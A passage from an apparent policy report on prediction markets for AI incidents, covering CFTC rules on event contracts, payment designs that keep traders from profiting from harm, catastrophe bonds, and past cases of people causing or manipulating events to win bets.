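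The ban on manipulable contracts is broad, but it relies heavily on exchanges to judge their own products. An exchange certifies that a contract is sound and can open trading a day later. If the CFTC disagrees, it can bring an enforcement case. It can also suspend the listing while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or seeks a change in the terms. The agency calls this authority limited. It also relies on exchanges to file properly, and in November 2026 EconoTimes reported that it was examining whether Kalshi had properly notified it of some proposed contracts.

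### Too strict or too lenient?

Eight senators, including Jeff Merkley, a Democrat from Oregon, urged the CFTC in an April 2026 letter to prohibit all contracts on elections, war, military action, terrorism and sports. They thought it already had the power to do so. The Pechanga Band of Indians, a tribe in California, went further, arguing that the statute itself bars contracts on the activities it lists, so the agency has nothing to decide. Susquehanna, a large trading firm, and the Coalition for Prediction Markets, an industry group, wanted the agency to drop blanket prohibitions. The coalition argued that the law requires a specific finding about the public interest.

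The industry has the stronger legal argument, because a law meant as a ban would be unlikely to say "may determine". But the senators got much of what they wanted on terrorism and war, because the CFTC now expects nearly all such contracts to fail its review. They lost on procedure, since a contract survives if the agency runs out of time, and an order to block one needs written findings that the exchange can challenge in court. The CFTC defends this by pointing out that a ban wastes what the exchange spent on the contract and removes any use it had for hedging or information.

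Neither side's preferred rule would have much effect on contract A, because the senators' list contains no accidents and case-by-case review starts only if a contract involves something on the list. The dispute over blanket bans therefore matters for misuse and catastrophes, but mostly not for AI accidents.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told the CFTC that betting on elections and pending geopolitical events is also contrary to the public interest. It thought contracts on terrorism, assassination and war were dangerous largely because government officials with inside information could easily abuse them. The Special Rule probably doesn't cover contract D, but this reasoning would apply to it, because an AI company's regulators could know for months that a damning report was coming.

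Some critics object to weighing costs and benefits at all. IATP, a policy institute that works on farming and trade, argued that no exchange had proposed a contract on an assassination because it would be morally repugnant, even if some investors could profit from it. The CFTC's list of factors doesn't cover this objection, or Sandel's worry that bets on death coarsen people. The agency may be dealing with repugnance indirectly by expecting contracts on terrorism and war to fail. Gayed reports that on December 3, the day before the final rule, the agency also proposed restrictions on advertising, paid influencers and credit-card deposits. Those could reduce gambling on disasters for fun, but they wouldn't deter a saboteur, who would bet without seeing an advertisement.

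Congress could ban some contracts outright instead of leaving the decision to the agency. In March 2026 Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the DEATH BETS Act, which would prohibit contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and individual deaths. In January Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from New York, had proposed barring federal officials from trading on government decisions they have inside information about. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. A version of Schiff's bill that covered all deaths would settle the doubt about contract C, but it still wouldn't cover a contract on an outage that killed nobody.

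States can't easily ban these contracts themselves. The CFTC claims exclusive authority over event contracts on registered exchanges, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2026, although several states are still fighting the exchanges in court. If the CFTC wins, a state that thinks contract A endangers its water supply will have to persuade the federal government to ban it.

### Platforms outside the United States

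The Special Rule applies to exchanges that have registered with the CFTC. A platform that hasn't registered may not offer any event contracts to the American public. In January 2022 the CFTC fined Polymarket $1.4 million for running an unregistered market, and the company agreed to keep Americans out. Polymarket has since bought a registered exchange and operates it alongside its international platform.

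The main American restriction on the international platform is on who may trade, not on what they may bet on. US swaps law applies to activity abroad only if it has a direct and significant connection with American commerce, or if somebody is trying to evade the rules. The contract on a nuclear detonation shows how little the law restricts what the platform lists, since the company itself decided to remove it.

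Americans can also disguise their location with software that costs a few dollars a month. A ban on American customers will hardly deter a criminal who plans to attack a hospital. So if the CFTC blocked contract B, a gang could look for a similar one on a platform that doesn't check identities, where the police would find it harder to trace the buyer.

Supporters use this to argue for allowing such contracts on registered exchanges, which at least know who their customers are. The argument has some merit, but it assumes that the registered contract would replace the offshore one. A gang could keep using the offshore platform, and might find it easier to win money there if professional traders used both and kept the prices in line. Banning contract B from registered exchanges would at least keep it away from the millions of people who already have accounts there, whose bets would add to the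 money an attacker could win.

The CFTC may still extend its rules to prediction markets built on a blockchain. After the June draft, the accounting firm KPMG (2026) expected that later rules might address how the law applies to them. Such rules would be hard to enforce against some crypto platforms, which have no company to fine and consist of little more than a program that anyone can use and nobody can easily switch off.

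## Contracts designed so that nobody gains from harm

A ban can't reach every platform, and a regulator who judges contracts one by one can only choose among those that exchanges submit. Some economists and computer scientists would step in earlier, when the contracts are designed, and change what they pay so that nobody can profit from an AI incident. It would then matter much less who trades.

### A payment rule that never rewards harm

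A market on whether a product will launch on time may tempt an employee to delay the launch, just as a market on terrorist attacks may tempt a terrorist to carry one out. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for payment rules that don't create this temptation. They call a rule principal-aligned if no forecaster can gain by making the outcome worse for the principal, the sponsor who pays for the forecasts.

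This work began with proper scoring rules, which are payment formulas under which a forecaster earns the most, on average, by reporting their true belief. In a simple version of the quadratic rule, one of the oldest, a forecaster who puts the chance of harm at *p* receives 1 − *p*² dollars if no harm occurs and 2*p* − *p*² if it does. The rule encourages honesty, but a forecaster can still earn more by causing the harm. One who honestly reports an 8% chance of an outage earns about 93 cents on average, while one who reports 100% and then causes the outage earns $1.

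Adding a dollar to the payment when no harm occurs solves the problem. The forecaster then receives

- 2 − *p*² if no harm occurs
- 2*p* − *p*² if harm occurs

If the forecaster's true belief is *q*, the average payment is

(1 − *q*)(2 − *p*²) + *q*(2*p* − *p*²) = 1 + (1 − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)²

The report *p* appears only in the last term, which is a penalty for reporting anything other than *q*, so honesty is still optimal. For any given report, the forecaster gets 2(1 − *p*) dollars more without harm than with it, a difference that is never negative and is zero only if the report was 100%. Planning the harm in advance doesn't help either, because an honest forecaster's average payment falls from $2 when harm is impossible to $1 when it is certain. Shi and colleagues characterize all the principal-aligned proper scoring rules. For a yes-or-no event, they are the rules under which an honest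 forecaster's average payment never rises with the chance of harm.

The rule also rewards warnings that people act on. Suppose the payments are multiplied by 1,000 to make them worth having, and an engineer correctly reports a 30% chance of an outage. On average, the engineer earns $1,490 if the water company ignores the report and $1,896 if the company fixes the fault and the chance drops to 1%. Someone who had bought contract A, on an accidental outage caused by an AI agent, would lose money if the company fixed the fault.

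This gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the true chance is 8%, and the water company acts only on forecasts of at least 15%. Reporting 8% earns $1,846, while reporting 15% gets the fault fixed and earns $1,960. The company might not mind a few exaggerated warnings, but it would learn to discount them. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that proper scoring rules can generally reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this.

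### Why somebody has to pay, and how much

An exchange could not offer this rule without a sponsor. In ordinary trading, gains and losses add up to zero whether or not the outage happens, so any bet on the outage must leave one trader better off if it happens and another better off if it doesn't. Under the aligned rule, every forecaster does better without an outage, and the sponsor (a government, an insurer or the water company itself) has to pay the difference.

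Shi and colleagues proved that with *n* forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism will in the worst case cost the sponsor on the order of *n* times as much as one without this protection. A market can divide one pot of money among everyone who improves the forecast, but a principal-aligned mechanism has to give every employee who could cause an outage something to lose. With a hundred such employees and payments of up to $2,000 each, the company would owe nearly $200,000 after a year without an outage in which they had all forecast a low risk. It could roughly halve this by subtracting $1,000 from every payment, which wouldn't change anyone's incentives. But the employees would then owe up to $1,000 each after an outage, and few would agree to that.

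The company could also pay less, but an engineer who believes the chance is 15% and reports 5% already loses only $10 on average. If the company would switch off the agent at 15%, and the engineer's job depends on the agent, $10 won't be enough to make the engineer report honestly.

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) studies this problem using the example of a city that asks experts how much to spend on flood barriers. Some experts own property that the barriers would devalue, and others have ties to construction companies. Wüthrich and colleagues proved that if the decision depends on the forecasts at all, no finite budget can guarantee that such interests won't distort it. The unavoidable distortion grows with the size of the outside interests relative to the budget. When the interest comes from a briber who weighs the expected gain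 against the expense, a large enough budget can make bribery unprofitable. In their flood example, adding forecasters also reduces the distortion, because each has less influence on the decision, but it makes the aligned rule more expensive.

A principal-aligned rule doesn't stop people from concealing harm, and can encourage them to. The sponsor can base payments only on harm it knows about, so an employee who forecast 8% receives $1,840 more if the outage never comes to light. Employees who were most confident that the agent was safe lose the most if they are wrong, so they have the strongest reason to keep quiet. For contract D, on an official finding that an AI system caused a serious breach, the rule would give the officials who write the finding a financial reason to suppress it. A sponsor could withhold payments until an outside auditor had checked the records, or pay employees extra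 for reporting an incident promptly. Either would help, but the rule works best for harms that nobody can hide, such as a blackout.

### Capping what a saboteur can win

A cheaper approach is to let somebody gain from the harm but limit how much. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed the market scoring rule, under which forecasters take turns changing a single public probability. Each receives the score for the new probability minus the score for the old one, so each in effect pays off the previous forecaster. The sponsor pays only the difference between the scores for the first and last probabilities, however many people take part. To a trader, this looks like an automated market maker that raises its price as people buy.

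In the logarithmic version, the score is *b* times the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability given to what happened. The liquidity parameter, *b*, is a sum of money that sets the size of the stakes. A trader who buys until the price rises from *p* to *r* makes *b* × ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens and loses *b* × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)) if it doesn't. Suppose a sponsor opens contract C, on a thousand deaths from AI, at 2% with *b* set to $1,000.

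| Buyer pushes the price from 2% to | Loss if the event doesn't happen | Profit if it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $85 | $1,609 |
| 60% | $896 | $3,401 |
| 99% | $4,585 | $3,902 |

The most the buyer can win is $1,000 × ln 50, about $3,900, and winning the last few hundred dollars of that costs far more than a few hundred dollars. A terrorist who made an attack 60% likely would gain about $1,680 on average here, compared with $89,000 from the order book described earlier.

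The cap limits only what the terrorist can win from the sponsor. If another trader thinks 60% is too high and sells until the price is back at 2%, the terrorist can buy again and win another $3,400 from that trader. The sponsor would therefore also have to limit each person's total holdings. The cap would be useless if another venue ran a larger market on the same event.

Keeping stakes small loses less information here than in ordinary trading, because the market maker is always willing to trade. Hanson points out that if one person knows something about an event, and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing, an ordinary market can't extract that person's knowledge, because nobody would take the other side of the bet. An engineer who notices a dangerous fault in an obscure AI agent is in this position.

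Still, a cap low enough to deter harm also reduces the reward for revealing a secret. The OpenAI employee in the Medicare example thinks there is a 90% chance of an official announcement when the price is 20 cents. With *b* at $1,000, the employee can expect to make about $1,150 by trading. The repair engineer, who starts from a price of 8 cents, could make up to $2,500 by prolonging the outage, which is more than the $1,000 the engineer expects to lose from the risk of getting caught. Cutting *b* to $100 reduces the engineer's maximum gain to about $250, well below that expected loss, but it also reduces the employee's expected profit to about $115.

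Traders may also delay revealing what they know. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which an expert gets one clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, and the public gets one on Monday. Any two clues that differ reveal the answer. If the expert trades on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that everyone will know the answer on Monday. If the expert stays quiet, there is a 75% chance that the expert can announce the answer on Tuesday and take the whole reward.

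A two-day delay could make a warning about an attack useless. Ban proposes paying less for a prediction the later it comes, which makes traders reveal what they know promptly in almost all settings. This would also reduce the winnings of a saboteur who bought shortly before striking, but not of one who planned ahead.

### Hanson's second attempt at terrorism futures

After the Pentagon cancelled PAM, Hanson defended the kind of market that the senators had wrongly accused the team of building in *Designing Real Terrorism Futures* (2006), which considers how markets might forecast the targets and methods of terrorist attacks. The blog post *terrorism futures* reviews the proposal and finds it somewhat plausible that people have useful information on targets and methods. Hanson argues that the prices could be useful even if they only distinguished one-in-a-thousand risks from one-in-a-million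 risks.

That requirement sounds easy to meet, and it would suit contract B, on criminals using AI to shut down a hospital network. Each of many hospitals has a tiny chance of being attacked in a given month, and the police would like to know which ones to protect. But a logarithmic market pays very little for that knowledge. Suppose a contract on one hospital starts at one in a million, with *b* at $1,000. A trader who knows that the true chance is one in a thousand can expect to make about $6 by correcting the price. A gang that plans to attack the hospital can stake about $700 and win $13,000. Raising *b* until the honest trader can expect to make $600 would let the gang win more than $1.3 million.

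So a market on single targets needs another protection. One of Hanson's proposals is to reduce traders' anonymity. The reviewer thought his "reduced" level was about as much anonymity as the US government would allow anyway, and wasn't sure that anonymity makes prices more informative. If it doesn't, the exchange loses little by identifying every trader. That may be too optimistic for markets on AI companies, because employees would be breaking a confidence by trading and might not trade if they were identified.

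Hanson also proposed hiding some prices, so that attackers couldn't check whether somebody had given away their plan. The reviewer doubted that this problem was real and thought that hiding prices would be harder than it sounds. The exchange would have to delay telling traders about their trades and about how much money they had left for other trades, which would put many of them off. It is also unclear how to hide the price of a contract on an attack "within the next week" when most contracts would cover much longer periods.

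Hiding the price of contract B would let the police and the hospital prepare without alerting the gang, but the public and other hospitals would get no warning. It also wouldn't prevent any kind of wrongful profit, because the gang would still collect when the contract settles.

The reviewer also worried that governments might not act on the prices. Much of the spending that politicians describe as defence against terrorism goes to favoured local projects. A market that showed which targets need protecting would make this more embarrassing but might not stop it.

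### Other safeguards

Exchanges can make harm less profitable without a sponsor or a new payment formula. But as *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) warns, a market that resists one form of manipulation can still be exposed to another. For example, a strict procedure for disputed settlements doesn't stop people from trading on secret information.

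| Safeguard | Wrongful profit it mainly blocks | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position limits | Causing large disasters for money | Cheap acts, such as editing a log |
| Identity checks | Crimes that police can trace to a trader | Harm that looks accidental |
| Excluding people with control | Slow repairs and delayed reports | Criminals, and insiders' friends |
| Delayed or forfeited payouts | Harm or concealment that later comes to light | Whatever investigators miss |
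| Play money | Nearly all profit in cash | Mischief and showing off |
| Contracts on totals | Causing or prolonging a single incident | People who affect many incidents or do the counting |
| Contracts on a policy's effect | Causing a single incident, if they use totals | Misleading the people who choose the policy |

According to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), older US election markets typically limited each trader's position to between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars per market. For AI incidents, a limit on the number of contracts would work better than a limit on the stake, because a saboteur makes the most money when contracts are cheap. PAM's $100 limit would let the repair engineer buy two and a half times as many contracts at 8 cents as the OpenAI employee could buy at 20 cents. If both were limited to 1,000 contracts, the employee could still expect to make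 $700, but the engineer would have no reason to work slowly, because the delay only pays off with about 2,200 contracts. The engineer's numbers are invented, but a contract limit compares favorably whenever insiders trading on secrets pay more per contract than saboteurs do.

Limits on how much traders can spend can also help with settlement. Wüthrich and colleagues describe later research on traders who vote on the outcome, as Alice and Bob did in the earlier game. If each trader can spend only a limited amount, a suitable payment for voting can make them all vote honestly.

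These safeguards fail if one person can open several accounts. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that six newly created crypto wallets made about $1.2 million on Polymarket after buying in the hours before Iran's strike on Israel in October 2024. Nobody could tell from the wallets alone whether they belonged to six people or one. Identity checks would show this and raise a criminal's chance of getting caught, which is one of the terms in the break-even condition. They would do much less to deter the slow engineer, who could be identified and still claim that the repair was difficult.

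The obvious remedy for the engineer is to bar people with control over the outcome from trading. An exchange could get staff lists from water companies and AI developers, but it can't get a list of their friends, or of criminals. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that better platform design can't fully keep privileged government information out of markets on geopolitics without controls at the source. Barring people with control also excludes those who know the most.

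One compromise would let insiders hold only the "no" side. The water company's engineers could then profit from keeping the water running but not from a longer outage. If they stopped buying "no" contracts or sold the ones they held, other traders might take it as a warning. That warning would be weaker than a purchase of "yes" contracts, and the engineers would have a reason to hide an outage, but the price would still reflect some of what they know.

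Delaying payouts gives investigators time to find out who caused the harm. The exchange could then confiscate that person's winnings, much as the law stops a murderer from collecting on the victim's life insurance. Sellers should have to wait too. If they lost their winnings whenever a breach came to light within a year, they could no longer profit by hiding one for a few weeks. A year would also be long enough to cover a case like the Medicare breach, which took twelve weeks to surface. Contract D could also drop its tight deadline, so that publishing a report a week late wouldn't change the payout.

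Waiting is expensive, however. Someone who sells contract A at 8 cents puts up 92 cents to earn 8. If that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, an extra year of waiting costs the seller nearly half the profit, unless the exchange pays interest.

Using play money almost eliminates the problem of people profiting from harm, but it may also remove much of the market's benefit. Hanson cites a comparison in which play-money markets predicted the 2000 Oscar winners better than four out of five columnists who made forecasts at the same time. Film fans enjoy arguing about the Oscars and have plenty of public information. But an engineer who knows about a dangerous AI agent has little reason to share that knowledge for play money, so these markets seem better suited to collecting public opinion on AI risk than to uncovering secrets.

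### Totals and policies

PAM's regular contracts on deaths covered totals rather than individual attacks. Covering total outages would greatly reduce the moral hazard in contract A. Suppose a contract pays 1 cent for every outage that AI agents accidentally cause in a year, and traders expect twenty, so it costs 20 cents. The engineer's $400 buys 2,000 contracts. Raising the chance of one extra outage from 50% to 95% would increase the engineer's expected payout by $9, compared with $2,250 under the original contract.

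This only works if the payment rises smoothly with the number of outages. A contract that pays $1 if there are at least 25 outages is just as dangerous as contract A when the count reaches 24 in late December. Basing the payment on a total also doesn't protect against an AI developer whose careless update could cause fifty outages at once, or an official who decides what counts as an outage. And because a total doesn't show what any one water company should fix, it would be more useful to public agencies than to the companies running the agents.

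A contract on the effect of a policy could be more useful. Traders might forecast how many outages there would be if the government let AI agents in water systems have live internet access, and how many if it didn't. As with PAM's conditional contracts, the exchange would cancel bets on the option the government rejects. Each forecast could cover the total number of outages, so a trader who caused one would earn very little.

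But a policy market creates a new way to profit from harm, by misleading the government. Suppose the contract covers a single outage, and prices put its chance at 40% with internet access and 5% without, while the true chances are 20% and 5%. The government will choose the option with the lower forecast and forbid access, and the exchange will then cancel bets on what happens with access. So a trader who knows the true chances can't earn anything by correcting the 40%.

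The trader therefore pushes the accurate 5% up to 25%, then lowers the 40% to 20%. The government now allows internet access, which makes an outage four times as likely. The false bet costs the trader nothing because it was on the rejected option, and the correct one makes about $92 on average in a logarithmic market with *b* at $1,000. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) discusses Othman and Sandholm's general result that in certain decision markets, even a neutral, fully informed trader may gain by causing a worse choice.

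The standard solution is for the government to choose partly at random, so that bets on either option might count. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that this means sometimes choosing an option that is forecast to be worse. That may be acceptable for a company testing two advertisements, but a minister who gave a dangerous AI agent access to the water supply because of a random draw would probably have to resign.

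*Proxy Forecasting* suggests asking instead about something that people will observe whatever the government decides. For AI agents, a contract might pay if an independent lab finds that an agent shuts down a simulated water system within a thousand trials. An engineer who suspects a fault could bet on it without putting a real water system at risk. Developers could still train their agents to pass the test, and lab staff could leak or falsify the results. But this would be settlement manipulation or insider trading rather than sabotage, and the worst outcome is a misleading price. The design probably suits accidents better than crimes, since no laboratory can test what a gang will decide to do.

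Some contracts may be impossible to make safe. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), which proposes letting AI agents take over many functions of a prediction market, still concludes that exchanges should not list contracts "whose incentives encourage harm". A contract on an attack against one named hospital should probably be excluded. Even small stakes attract people willing to cause harm, identity checks deter only those who fear the police, and a contract on the total number of attacks across hospitals would lose the information that made the original useful.

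### Bonds that investors lose when disaster strikes

With a catastrophe bond, the public can take only the side that loses money if a catastrophe happens. Insurers use these bonds to cover hurricanes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. An AI developer would set up a separate legal entity to issue the bond and hold investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors interest, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to cover the damage. Otherwise they would get it back when the bond ended.

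Buying the bond is like selling contract C, except that only the developer can take the other side. The developer has real losses to cover with the payout, such as compensation for victims. This applies the old principle of insurable interest. A terrorist, or a speculator who wants AI regulation to fail, can't buy the side that receives the payout.

The proposal considers three kinds of trigger for payment. The first is an award of damages by a court, which is accurate but may take years. The second is a measurable event, which insurers call a parametric trigger, such as an AI system gaining access on its own to more than a set amount of resources. This would be quick, but it is hard to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. The third is total losses from AI across the industry passing a threshold, which avoids arguments about whose system was responsible but weakens each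 developer's reason to be careful. The proposal's most practical near-term design combines the first two: a measurable technical failure would move the money into escrow, and a court would have to confirm liability before anybody received it.

AI Frontiers estimates that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money per year, though this is a guess because there is no record of AI catastrophes to base it on. Investors in new and poorly understood risks demand much more than their expected loss, so AI Frontiers adds four to six times that amount, for a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million.

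The coupon is therefore a poor guide to the probability of a disaster. By the proposal's own figures, somebody who read 14% as the chance of losing the money would overestimate it sevenfold. Changes in the bond's price could still be informative, especially if investors demanded more from one developer than from another. The proposal would encourage this with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safety practices that would raise or lower its coupon. Developers would also have to publish risk data and accept outside audits, and the public might learn more from these than from the price. But an employee who knows that a model is dangerous can't profit by buying protection, because only the developer can hold it.

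These bonds don't remove every bad incentive. Investors gain if a catastrophe stays hidden or if a court decides that AI wasn't responsible. A developer with cover may take less care, as with any insurance, though having to pay a higher coupon for unsafe practices would partly offset this. A developer could also profit from its own accident if the trigger were purely parametric and the terms didn't limit the payout to actual losses. For example, the bond might release $400 million after an event that cost the developer only $50 million.

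Investors can also undo the design with other trades, so a rule about one contract can't guarantee that its holder would prefer to avoid a disaster. According to AI Frontiers, a catastrophe would probably hurt technology shares too, and investors could collect the bond's coupon while betting against those shares. For example, an investor might hold $1 million of the bond and sell short $5 million of technology shares. If a disaster wiped out the bond and cut share prices by 30%, the investor would lose $1 million on the bond but make $1.5 million on the shares, a net gain of $500,000.

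The amounts are also small compared with the possible losses. At the $10 million per life used in one Manifold market, a thousand deaths come to $10 billion, and a $500 million bond would cover 5% of that. The proposal forecasts a market of $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators make cover compulsory and investors gain confidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private markets could just about absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, but not the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. It also predicts that insurers will keep struggling with criminal misuse, partly because of moral hazard among third parties. Bonds therefore look more promising for accidents than for attacks like the one in contract B.

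The main obstacle to AI catastrophe bonds is finding a parametric trigger that both sides accept, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says that no market has formed for lack of one. A trigger such as an outage at an AI provider, or the provider's withdrawal of a faulty model, may bear little relation to what insured companies lose. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) gives as an example of this mismatch the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, in which a faulty security update crashed millions of Windows computers.

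AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, their refusal would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. That might be right, but investors may also refuse because they dislike a bond whose terms nobody can define precisely. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* expects companies with similar AI risks to pool their smaller losses first. More data on incidents would make it easier to agree on a trigger, so the bonds may only become practical after some of the accidents that their prices were meant to help people foresee.

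## Have people caused harm to win a bet?

Safer contracts are more expensive or provide less information, so their value depends on how often people would otherwise cause harm to get paid. People have bombed a team bus and an airliner for a payout. But as of early December 2026, there seems to be no reported case of anyone causing an AI incident, or physically hurting someone, to win an event contract. People who cheat on prediction markets have mostly tried to change the record used to settle a contract, which is usually easier than changing the event.

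### Causing the event

On 11 April 2017, three bombs hidden in a hedge exploded beside the bus of Borussia Dortmund, a German football club whose shares trade on the stock market. The bombs injured a player and a policeman but killed nobody. Prosecutors said the bomber, a 29-year-old known in court as Sergei W., had bought options that day to sell Dortmund shares at a set price, according to FourFourTwo's *Dortmund bus bomber sentenced to 14 years in prison*. He allegedly took out a loan to pay for the bet. DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018) reports that he stood to gain more than half a million euros if the attack caused a severe fall in the share price. The court convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder.

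Sergei W. said he had only wanted to frighten people. According to VOA, he left notes at the scene attributing the attack to Islamic State. A saboteur would similarly have to disguise the cause of an outage to collect on contract A. But Sergei W.'s trades helped expose him. German police arrested him ten days after the bombing, and prosecutors said he had bought the options through the internet connection of the team's hotel.

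Hanson argued that nobody would close the stock market because a short seller might poison some Tylenol. The Dortmund bombing shows that the danger is real, though known cases like it are very rare. It also makes the earlier calculation for contract C, on a thousand deaths from AI, less reassuring, because Sergei W. was willing to risk killing a busload of people for roughly twice the most a terrorist could expect to gain from that contract. That maximum was $290,000, which had seemed far too little to persuade anyone.

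People have done worse for insurance money. In 1955 Jack Gilbert Graham hid a bomb in his mother's luggage before she flew out of Denver, and it killed all 44 people on board. At the airport he had bought $37,500 of flight insurance on her life, worth more than $400,000 today. Graham also expected to inherit from her and seems to have resented her, so he might have killed her without the insurance. There is probably no reliable count of killings for insurance money, because the successful ones look like accidents or illness. The old rule of insurable interest keeps strangers from buying a policy on someone's life, but it doesn't stop relatives like Graham.

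In sport, people change events for gamblers without hurting anyone. In August 2010, two Pakistani bowlers bowled three no-balls (illegal deliveries) at agreed moments in a cricket match in London, on the instructions of their captain and his agent. A reporter posing as a gambler had paid the agent £150,000. A court jailed all four men the following year. A no-ball gives the other team only one run, and without the reporter's recordings the three bowled in London would have looked like ordinary mistakes. The repair engineer who works slowly to collect on contract A is in much the same position as the bowlers.

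The closest suspected case on a prediction market comes from the summer of 2025, when people kept throwing sex toys onto the court during women's basketball games in the United States and Polymarket took bets on whether it would happen again. Sportico's *The sex toys are a red herring* describes an anonymous user who bet $13,044 on a throw a few hours before one occurred, and made more than $6,000. Sportico suggests the bettor may have been the thrower, but this is speculation. The user paid about 68 cents per contract, so other traders already thought a throw was likely. There were also motives other than betting: two arrested men said they had wanted to go viral, according to DL News, and a cryptocurrency group claimed some of the throws as marketing for a new coin.

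There is much better evidence about George Santos, a former congressman who traded on his own travel plans. Kalshi had a contract on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. According to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026), the regulator found that Santos bought "yes" contracts, asked his followers what kind of suit he should wear, and sold after the price jumped. He then posted a video insisting he would attend, and about 40 minutes later started buying "no" contracts. On the day of the speech he announced that he was watching from an airport, and sold the "no" contracts at a profit.

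Santos made about $17,500. In July the CFTC settled with him in its first manipulation case over a prediction market. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, but he had to give up the profit, pay an equal penalty and stop trading for three years, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement* (2026). Kalshi banned him for life and fined him a further $71,356, WNYC's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life* reports.

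If Santos pays all of this, he will be about $89,000 worse off than if he had never traded. But someone who cared only about the money would still make money on average if the chance of getting caught were below about one in six.

Kalshi's rules already forbade what Santos did. They bar anyone with influence over an outcome from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". This would cover the repair engineer, and probably most of the staff at the water company. But Santos was unusually easy to catch, because the contract named him and he posted his changes of plan online, while the engineer would not need to say anything in public.

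### Trading before an attack

Some people may have profited from attacks that others carried out. In the days before 11 September 2001, traders bought unusually large numbers of put options on United and American, the airlines whose planes the hijackers crashed. On 10 September, they traded 4,516 puts on American, compared with 748 calls, the options that gain when the price rises.

Poteshman (2006), in *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001*, found that put buying was unusually high compared with normal options trading, as one would expect if some investors had known of the attacks. The 9/11 Commission, which could identify who had placed the orders, reached the opposite conclusion, as Snopes recounts. It traced 95% of the United Airlines puts bought on 6 September to a single US institution that was also buying American Airlines shares and had no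 conceivable link to al-Qaeda. Much of the trading in American Airlines followed a tip in an investment newsletter.

The Commission's evidence is better. Poteshman could measure how unusual the volume was, but a newsletter can produce the same spike as a conspiracy.

A similar dispute followed the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. In *Trading on Terror?* (2023), the law professors Robert Jackson and Joshua Mitts reported that short selling of the main American fund that holds Israeli shares jumped five days before the attack. They also calculated that short sellers of one Israeli company had gained 3.2 billion shekels. The Tel Aviv Stock Exchange rejected their conclusions and pointed out that its prices are in agorot, hundredths of a shekel, so the figure should have been 32 million. The mistake doesn't affect the data on the American fund. But short sellers had other reasons to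 bet against Israel that autumn, including months of political turmoil, and no one seems to have shown publicly that any of them knew of the attack in advance.

Prediction markets have produced suspicious trades of the same kind, such as those of the six new Polymarket wallets that made about $1.2 million. *ForesightFlow* (2026) dates them to the hours before the US–Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026, when the wallets bought for as little as 10 cents. (*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* links the same numbers to the Iranian strike of October 2024, so one of the two dates is probably wrong.)

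In one case, prosecutors have charged someone who had a part in the event he bet on. A US Special Forces soldier helped plan the raid that removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and allegedly used what he knew to win more than $400,000 on Polymarket, according to Deseret News (2026). Prosecutors accuse him of trading on secret information, and nobody has suggested that he promoted the raid in order to win. *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October the government was still arguing that US derivatives law covers such contracts.

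Even proof that someone traded on foreknowledge of an attack would not show that the chance of profit caused it. Al-Qaeda and Hamas had other reasons to attack, though trading profits could have helped pay for later attacks.

### Changing the record

Polymarket used to settle its bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris with a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. On 6 April 2026 its reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, although other sources showed nothing of the kind, as Euronews (2026) reports. On 15 April it happened again. An anonymous user who had bet on 22°C that day collected $21,398, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Deseret News puts the total payouts at about $35,000. (Euronews gives a higher figure.)

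France's weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering. It told DL News that the complaint was based partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". A rumour that somebody used a hair dryer is unverified, and nobody seems to have been arrested. Pilots use the air temperature to work out how much runway they need, so a false reading at an airport could in principle endanger people who had no part in the bet.

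Polymarket users bet a larger sum, $1.3 million, on whether Russia would take the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of November 2025. The outcome depended on an online map by the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. Shortly before the contract settled, somebody edited the map to show Russian forces at a key intersection, although there was no sign of an advance there. The contract paid out, and the edit was gone by the next morning. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that some buyers stood to make as much as 33,000%, which means they had paid about a third of a cent for each dollar they stood to receive.

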